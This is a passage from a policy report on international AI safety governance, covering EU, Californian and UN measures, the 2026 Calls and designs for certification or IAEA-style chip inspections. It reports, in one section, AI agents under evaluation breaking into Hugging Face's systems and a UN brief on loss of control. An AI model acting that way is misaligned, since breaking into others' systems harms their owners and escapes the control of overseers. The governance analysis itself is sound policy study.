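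This is a weak form of hardening by reference. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Act lets providers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but that following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply. Only a harmonised European standard can create that presumption, and nobody has finished one for general-purpose models. A Codex food standard has more legal weight in this respect because it carries a presumption of compliance under the WTO agreement. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it.

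### How American states used company practice

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed at frontier developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, issue reports on new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

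The law does not set the thresholds in the framework, so California enforces a standard that the regulated company wrote for itself and can rewrite, provided it publishes the new version and explains any important change.

Anthropic's experience shows how often this can happen. It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety policies, links to the California law. The first version is dated 19 December 2025. Anthropic revised it three times in the next seven months:

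- In March 2026 it changed the risk tiers in all four categories of risk.
- In June it changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical or biological weapons.
- In July it changed the threshold for automated research again, to match its latest Responsible Scaling Policy.

In July, at least, the voluntary policy changed first and the legal document followed. The changes may have been improvements, and Anthropic said that the June ones tracked the threats better. But outsiders would have found this hard to judge, because the earlier versions were no longer on the hosting site when the researchers collected the documents.

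New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's approach, and Illinois has also made parts of company practice legally required. A company that operates in all three states will probably write one framework that meets the strictest state's rules. This could make company practice more uniform across the country without a federal law.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

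The accord calls for an outside audit, which California does not require. The auditors could supply some of the monitoring that the 2023 promises to the White House lacked, if they are independent and the public learns what they find. But a company that ignores its auditor under the accord risks mainly embarrassment, whereas California can fine a company that breaks its published framework.

### International harmonisation or national law from shared material?

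Most of these texts share the idea that AI companies should publish safety frameworks. A few companies began doing so in 2023, others promised in Seoul to do the same, and the EU and California then built legal duties around the frameworks. The texts converged in content without an international body gaining any authority. Companies did most of the original writing, and the AI safety institutes played a smaller part.

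The resulting laws use similar terms but differ in substance. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how severe its effects could be. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the presumption in the EU but fall outside both the Korean class and California's definition of a frontier model. Governments could align these thresholds fairly easily, but aligning the rules on incidents would be harder because California and the EU use different categories of harm.

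Whether the strictest law becomes the international norm depends partly on what it makes companies change. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing arguments. Christoph argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare extra documents only for Europe, so European rules need not affect anyone else. Iradukunda argues that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Both could be right about different rules, because a developer can easily confine a reporting duty to one market, while a safeguard trained into a model will probably reach users everywhere.

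The Network's guidance could still gain legal force through these national laws. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practice into their frameworks. If a developer wrote the Network's testing method into its framework, it would have to follow that method or publicly change the framework. This could happen without giving the Network a charter or new powers, but the method would have to be specific enough for someone to notice when the developer departed from it.

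## Diplomatic record: which governments want a central AI body

National laws can make a voluntary testing method binding without a new international body. Some governments say they want a body as well, and since 2023 they have signed several declarations on the subject. A signature is weak evidence of what a government wants, because a leader can sign without passing a law or spending money. It helps to look also at which governments held back and what the signatories agreed to do.

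The series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration discussed cooperation in general terms and obliged nobody to do anything specific. The summit's most lasting product was probably a scientific one, the International AI Safety Report, which the attending countries commissioned, according to the House of Lords Library.

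In February 2025 a summit in Paris produced a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. According to the Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), 58 countries backed it, including China, France and India. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had hosted the first summit.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 to create two bodies on AI. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the months of negotiation that followed. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which passed without a vote. That makes it the most widely accepted of these texts, but it is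 a weak sign of enthusiasm, because a government that dislikes a resolution can let it pass by not objecting.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity. Two are American and two are Chinese. They write an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and military AI is outside their mandate. A secretariat helps with logistics but does not direct the science, and the UN does not have to approve the findings. The panel cannot set a standard, demand access to a model or require a government to reply. On the scales of legalization, it has more independence than the Network of AI safety institutes but no more authority.

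In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but it may arrive too late to be useful. The panel called the institutions for independent assessment of AI "embryonic" and found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that more than 40 governance frameworks exist, but hardly anyone tests whether they work. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

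This is a case for more testing capacity. The panel's mandate stops it from recommending who should have that capacity, so neither supporters nor opponents of a central body can claim its endorsement. Bradley McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubted the panel could be as apolitical as its mandate requires, since choosing what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions. He also thought spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which the panel favours, would make them more dependent on the companies whose power worries the panel.

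The Global Dialogue, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a meeting at which every government has an equal seat. It can discuss the panel's findings but cannot turn them into obligations. One of its chairs, the Estonian ambassador Rein Tammsaar, hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter.

The preparations suggest that many governments were most interested in capacity-building. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A government that mainly wants computers, training and data may well support a central body that provides them but have little interest in one that inspects AI laboratories.

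### The call for an international institution

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This and similar incidents were the stated reason for most of the diplomacy that followed.

The panel published its first brief, on loss of control, on 21 September. It used the term for cases where people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a real system had combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, since a failure in one company could spread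 across borders.

Several members were careful about tone. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bengio, at an event the same day, asked for a global, rational discussion that included the uncertainty. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, complained that people talked about AI either as the end of the world or as nothing to worry about.

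Also on 21 September, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. It is the clearest statement so far that a group of governments wants a central body. The full text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
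- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Finnish page lists 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Some press reports incorrectly said 22 countries. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India are not on the list, which was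 still open to other leaders.

The signatories promised only to "explore" an institution and named no deadline, budget or host. The institution would "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or just publishing a method for others to use. It would also convene states after a model crossed a threshold, but it has no stated power to decide what happens next. None of this is binding authority, although a later negotiation could add it. The Call uses the word "mandatory" only in its request about companies and does not specify who would require the testing.

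The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the Call the day it launched and urged member states to explore the institution (WAM, 2026). He has no vote, but he can give the idea publicity and perhaps staff time.

### The Security Council and the American refusal

Two days later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing, better verification and international incident reporting, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

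Their requests overlap heavily with the Call, but neither man is reported to have asked for a body that could stop a release. Both said their companies would slow down when necessary. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both had released new models in the week or so since they first called for the industry to pace itself. The requests are therefore weak evidence of what the companies would accept if a rule were expensive to follow, though they may still be sincere, since a company may want a common rule because it does not want to slow down alone.

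The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that governments should build their own expertise and institutions and use international cooperation to share best practices. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. His reasons were that the country was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, and that he would not stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

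Kratsios's position is compatible with the Network, which mostly shares best practices and whose first guidance draws heavily on an American draft. Trump's reasons are a bigger obstacle to a central body because, as in the testing game, a state that expects to keep its lead gains little from restraint. A better-designed body would not change that. The United States might reconsider if it saw evidence that its lead was small or that an American company's own model could do serious damage at home.

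China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. This sounds close to the Call, which China had not signed. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and his government offered to host it in Shanghai. So China wants a central body, but it has not shown that it wants one that could verify what Chinese developers do.

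The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate the technology, and his British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Neither country had signed the Call two days earlier. A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition, because a government may agree with a text and still prefer to launch its own.

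### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety. Six states signed it at launch: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies that signed include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their countries did not sign at launch. The EU had no official representative.

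Five of the six had already signed the September Call, so France was the only new state. The content is more practical, though. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, describes the main commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for assessing risks, using the work of the Network. It will cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.
- They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
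- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts test their models, and have a way to interrupt a model's operation.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The signatories will only study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. The French presidency presented the text as the first to combine company commitments with an internationally coordinated response, but this overstates its novelty, since 16 companies had made fairly detailed promises in Seoul in 2024.

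The repository could still matter. The Network has published joint reports, but a shared public collection of results would need somebody to maintain it, check the format and decide what was too sensitive to include, which is work for a secretariat. In several of the earlier cases, administrative work like this came long before any legal power, which often never followed.

However, only two of the Network's ten members, France and Canada, signed the text that relies on its work. The table shows which members signed each Call at launch and which signed an American-led declaration from November on the security of AI supply chains.

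| Network member | September Call | Paris Call | US-led supply-chain declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| European Union | Yes, by the Commission's president | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | No | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
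| United States | No | No | Yes |

Half of the Network's members have asked for exploration of an international institution. Only Canada signed both Calls, and Britain, which coordinates the Network, signed neither. At the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Her statement closely matches what the Network already does, and it suggests that Japan is satisfied with convergence of content and sees no need for centralisation.

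The supply-chain declaration also shows that the US government does not object to international groups as such. It signed the declaration with nine partners, including India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026) reported that they agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, power supplies and networks. The aim is to protect a shared advantage, and nobody would test the members' own models.

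### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which develop almost all leading models, have mostly dealt with each other directly. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The proposal did not cover export controls on chips, and China had not yet answered when Stanciuc (2026) described it in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

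Within a week, Trump and President Xi Jinping had met in Washington and, according to the White House, agreed to set up the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed on what the Americans call a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which was to meet again by November. Trump gave his speech against global regulation that same week, so his government evidently distinguishes between a body that could restrict American companies and a telephone line that could prevent a misunderstanding with China.

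The channel was not yet working when the two presidents prepared to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly. Bessent said the talks would cover how the two governments could warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, which would have brought the talks close to the Network's subject.

The main result Bessent announced afterwards was instead an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the new understanding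 would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would first have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human has to do to be "involved".

On civilian AI, Trump said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Both leaders can therefore claim to support safeguards without having accepted one that an outsider could check.

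Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China objected to "closed, exclusive groupings" when the State Department announced the supply-chain declaration. It would presumably also object to a safety body that the United States and its allies designed without it.

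### Britain, Canada and the G20

Britain has chosen to work through smaller partnerships and the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Burnham has promised to make AI central to that presidency and wants to advance international standards. Unlike both Calls, the G20 includes the United States, China and India. But it works by consensus, so the American refusal would still be an obstacle, and Britain has not publicly proposed a new institution. A common format for incident reports is more plausible than an agency.

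In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from 2024. According to the text published in the St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026), the countries will work on standards that allow each to recognise the other's security practices. They will share sensitive information, partly through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their technical staff will exchange findings regularly, and the governments will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

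Mutual recognition gave members of the Joint Aviation Authorities a practical reason to follow common standards. If Britain and Canada accepted each other's assessments of AI security, companies could avoid doing the same work twice, and other countries might want to join. Britain and Canada are some way from this, since neither requires frontier developers to obtain approval.

### Have the incidents worked like earlier crises?

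Leaders reacted about as fast as they did in 2008. The G20 called for a broader Financial Stability Forum two months after Lehman Brothers failed, and the September Call also came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The G20 then took five months to relaunch the Forum. Five months after the September Call would be late February 2027, so it is too early to say that the incidents have failed to produce an institution.

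Conditions are less favourable now than in 2008, however. The United States hosted the 2008 summit that demanded the reform, but in 2026 it is the main opponent. Millions of people also lost their jobs or savings in the financial crisis, which made inaction politically dangerous. The AI incidents alarmed specialists, but most voters lost nothing as a result of them.

Some of the diplomacy would probably have happened without the incidents. The UN created its panel and dialogue in 2025, Britain and Canada first signed their partnership in 2024, and the French presidency traces its November meeting to talks at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents' influence is easier to see in what governments discussed. Both Calls, Altman's and Amodei's requests, and the American proposal to China all include incident reporting, while the Bletchley signatories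 had concentrated on understanding the risks.

Earlier crises mostly sped up reforms that the leading governments could already accept. The US government currently accepts exchanging warnings with China and best practices with its allies. A worse incident would therefore be more likely to get the warning channel with China working quickly than to produce the institution that Finland and Norway want, unless it also changed how much the US government values its lead.

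## Design proposals for an international AI safety body

Governments that want an international institution for AI have said little about how it would work, so most of the detail comes from researchers. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals, some of them ten years old, into seven groups. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One would supply AI to countries that cannot build it and another would pool safety research, and neither would need authority over anyone. The table lists four designs that deal directly with safety standards or the evidence for them, starting with the one that needs the least power.

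| Design | Members | Main task | Information it would receive | Consequence of a breach | Body it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessor | Most governments | Summarise the evidence | Published research | None, as it sets no rules | Climate panel (IPCC) |
| Stronger Network | Governments with testing institutes | Write test standards | Members' methods and results | Embarrassment | Standards organisation (ISO) |
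| Jurisdictional certification | Governments that regulate AI | Audit national regulators | Laws, licences and regulators' records | Trade restrictions by other members | Aviation body (ICAO) |
| Inspectorate | Governments that accept inspections | Check data centres and training runs | Declarations, chip records and remote signals | Referral to the Security Council or loss of access to chips | Nuclear agency (IAEA) |

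In the testing game, the first two designs mostly improve what governments know about the risks and each other's models. Certification adds a penalty, and an inspectorate raises the chance of detecting a rush.

### A scientific assessor

Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate scientists to write it. The scientists assess the published research, and outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary, but their changes cannot contradict the full report. Ho and colleagues report that a recent volume had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers.

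This procedure is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but a government cannot easily dismiss a summary that its own delegates approved.

For AI, Ho and colleagues proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess matters such as dangerous capabilities and the effects of regulation on innovation. They thought it might also have to organise conferences and publish research agendas, because there was much less research to summarise than in climate science. Mulgan and colleagues, whose plan Maas and Villalobos describe, wanted an assessor that would collect its own facts, with a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems.

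Much of this design already exists in the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report. The panel's findings do not need UN approval, so the panel can work faster than the IPCC, but governments can also ignore its findings more easily.

Either kind of assessor would have trouble getting information, because much of the evidence about an AI model belongs to the company that built it. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the atmosphere without relying on oil companies. An assessor without its own testers depends on what companies publish and what the national institutes find.

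Delay is a more basic problem. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, during which several generations of AI models would be released and replaced. Maas and Villalobos also cite Roberts's point that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the IPCC. Ho and colleagues shared some of these doubts about their own proposal, and suggested that less formal panels might cope better with rapid change.

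Supporters can reply that an assessor need not copy the IPCC's timetable. One proposal combines a full report every three years with quick reports on urgent subjects. The UN panel published its brief on loss of control about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor can therefore work quickly, but a brief from 40 experts does not commit any government to its diagnosis.

The IPCC is a mixed precedent for those who hope an assessment body will grow into a stronger institution. Its first report, published in 1990, helped make the case for the UN climate convention, which governments signed two years later. But governments gave the job of running the treaty to other bodies, and after 38 years the IPCC still only writes reports.

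### A stronger Network

The next design would keep national institutes as the Network's members and give the Network a charter, a small permanent staff and the task of writing standards. The Financial Stability Board and the drug regulators' ICH made similar changes without taking authority from their members.

A secretariat could maintain the test methods and the public repository that the Paris Call promises. It could also run a secure system for sharing confidential information. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the example of one institute telling the others that a company intends to begin training a model on 1 September. He expects companies to favour some coordination of this kind because they would rather not give the same information to ten governments in ten formats.

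If the Network is to write standards, its members have to decide who else should take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships. One is the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration in May 2024, which are ten mostly rich countries and the EU. Another is the United States and China, with or without the other signatories.

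The third is the AI committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO has one member per country, usually the national standards body. Members propose a standard, experts draft it in a working group, and the members vote on it. In August 2024 the AI committee had 39 full members and 26 observers, and had published 31 standards. ISO normally reviews its standards only every five years and sells most of them. An AI safety institute cannot join in its own right, but it can advise its national standards body or have one of its experts nominated to a working group.

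| Membership | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Methods for studying how a model works inside |

The paper recommends using all three at once for different kinds of standard, with the institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent, and does not rank the three overall. The Seoul group has the most "high" ratings, but the ratings are judgements, and someone who cares most about legitimacy could reasonably prefer the slow committee. That committee would also be the easiest to use because it already exists. Under the first option, most of the institutes, including the British one, would need a new mandate and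 more staff.

The present Network is close to the first option, except that Kenya is a member and Germany and Italy are not.

The paper also suggests that the Seoul group could write standards quickly and submit them to ISO later. ISO adoption might give the standards more legal weight than the Network could, because a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement directs governments to base technical rules for goods on international standards, much as another WTO agreement did for food. But the agreement on goods does not cover online services, and people mostly use frontier AI as an online service.

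China and most poorer countries could reasonably object to a standard that the United States and its allies wrote without them. The paper predicts such resistance, and Ho and colleagues warn that a small group of like-minded governments can decide faster but may find it harder to bring in others later. They defend small groups because urgent risks may not leave time for a large one.

The ICH partly supports this defence, since China's drug regulator eventually joined a group that began with three markets. But regulators wanted to join the ICH because its guidelines were already in use in the largest drug markets. The Network cannot offer a comparable reason to join until some government accepts its tests as grounds for letting a model onto the market.

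### Certifying countries

In jurisdictional certification, an international body certifies each country's regulatory system, and other countries restrict trade with any country whose system fails. The closest existing example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members. It sets minimum standards in areas such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance, but national regulators license the pilots and inspect the airlines.

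In 1992 some of ICAO's members complained that others seemed unable to oversee their own airlines. According to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, this led to regular, mandatory audits of every member from 1999. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP* explains that auditors look for eight critical elements of a safety system, including suitable laws, qualified inspectors, and a regulator that makes airlines fix the problems it finds. A country's "Effective Implementation" score is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results* describes this score as a widely accepted measure.

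Governments keep some control over ICAO's audits. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that every audited country received a full confidential report and could choose whether to publish all of it or just a one-page chart. Countries can also ask ICAO to postpone audit activities, and ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* lists ten that were postponed at their request.

Thailand's experience shows what can happen to a country that fails an ICAO audit. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how the Thai regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights that March. Thailand did not fix the problem in time, and in June ICAO published a "significant safety concern". In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes its own assessments of foreign regulators, downgraded Thailand, which barred Thai airlines from starting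 new services to the United States. The EU considered a ban the same month and decided against one.

Thailand set up a new regulator and had it recertify the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

ICAO therefore found the fault, and each of the other governments decided separately whether to impose a penalty. ICAO also helps countries improve. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, it brought in experts from four countries to train the regulator's staff, and three other countries donated courses.

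Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would apply this system to AI through an International AI Organization. To get a certificate, a country would have to license three things:

- the training and release of models above a certain size, for which they suggest 10²⁴ computing operations
- the companies that train large models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company

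The suggested model-size threshold is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models, so it would now cover many fairly ordinary models. Trager and colleagues expected the organisation to adjust it over time.

Trager and colleagues want the international organisation's auditors to assess results as well as legislation. For example, a country with several large data centres might have a suitable law but a regulator that employs only three engineers and accepts companies' reports without checking them. The auditors would read the law, then check whether the regulator had ever verified a training run. If it had not, the country could hire more staff or ask the organisation to monitor its companies. This monitoring service is meant mainly for poorer countries that cannot afford their own regulator.

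If the country did nothing, it would lose its certificate. Other members would then ban imports of any product that relied on AI from that country, and members that make advanced chips could stop selling them there. A Danish firm that had built a medical program on one of the country's models, for example, would have to replace the model or stop selling the program to other members.

These bans would be national law, so governments would not need a treaty giving the organisation power to punish anyone. But they would still have to pass the laws, and each would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the bans a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with a country that failed certification would risk losing its own certificate.

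This system would probably work on a country like Thailand, which needed access to foreign airports more than foreign airports needed Thai airlines. It would work much less well on the United States, because most members would depend on American models. If the United States refused to seek a certificate, members would have to ban those models or break their own rules. FATF faced a similar problem when it gave the United States a failing grade but did not put it on the grey list. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one key market left, others could follow.

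Under the proposal, a core group could start the system and expand it, and countries with advanced AI industries could get more say in running it as an incentive to join. The proposal assumed that those countries would soon license frontier AI at home, which seemed more likely in 2023 than it does now. Without at least one of the two leading AI powers, the organisation would mostly certify countries that do not build frontier models.

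Capture by leading firms could weaken the system even if the United States joined it. An auditor who examines only the national regulator has to trust that regulator's view of the companies. The United States did well in ICAO's audits, yet the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

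That case also supports Trager and colleagues' reply that governments could run their own checks alongside the international ones. They also suggest giving other groups a share of the votes. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its votes equally among environmental, social and economic members.

Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft, and the plan to keep international inspectors out of the leading companies would suit those companies. But the paper gives a serious reason for the plan. Inspectors who learn how the best models work could leak that knowledge to a rival company or state, either deliberately or because their computers were hacked.

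### Inspecting data centres

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency's inspectors visit to check the figures, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If they find a discrepancy, the agency asks for an explanation and can request access to other places. Its board of 35 governments decides whether the country has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

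In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, far less than a bomb requires. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two sites where they expected to find the waste, and in April 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no nuclear sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

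The inspectors caught a false declaration from a few samples, but the governments on the Council did not agree on a penalty. A similar referral for AI would be weaker still, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto the Council's decisions. Trager and colleagues consider the Council too political and too slow for the purpose.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the same three tasks as the IAEA: writing safeguards, checking compliance and helping members benefit from the technology. That help, through training and access to computers, could give poorer countries a reason to join. The agency would concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models.

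Before a large training run, a company would declare where it planned to train the model, how it had assessed the risks and how it would protect the trained model from theft. The agency could compare the declaration with the computing power available. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 90 days they could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If the company had declared runs that used only 5 × 10²⁵, inspectors would ask what the chips had been used for during the other 75 days.

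The agency could do some of the checks remotely. It could send a coded request to a randomly chosen chip and see whether the response arrived in time, since a chip that is busy with an undeclared training run may respond too late. The delay can also reveal whether somebody has moved the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so the round trip to a chip 3,000 kilometres further away takes at least 20 milliseconds longer.

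Inspectors would then visit mainly to check these features for tampering, and they would not have to examine every chip. If a company had altered 1 per cent of its chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 0.1 per cent, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance, but so few altered chips would be of little use for secretly training a frontier model.

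This works only for data centres the agency knows about. Before 1991, the IAEA's inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Belfield therefore proposes a register that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. He thinks it could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

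The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the NPT, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries without IAEA safeguards. The new agreement would do the same for large quantities of advanced chips. Hoarding chips would not protect a country for long, because newer ones would soon make its stock uncompetitive.

The hardest objection for Belfield to answer is that any government would give up some sovereignty by admitting foreign inspectors to its most valuable laboratories. During the Cold War, Soviet objections to on-site inspections blocked arms control agreements. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Their fears had some basis, since some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology.

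Belfield would reduce the intrusion by limiting inspections to the largest data centres and to the chips themselves. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA protects the intelligence that governments share with it by limiting access to very few staff and punishing leaks. Similar rules could help an AI agency. But inspectors who saw only the chips would learn that a company had trained a large model, not whether the model was dangerous. Finding out would require testing the model, and governments would probably be even less willing to let an international agency do that.

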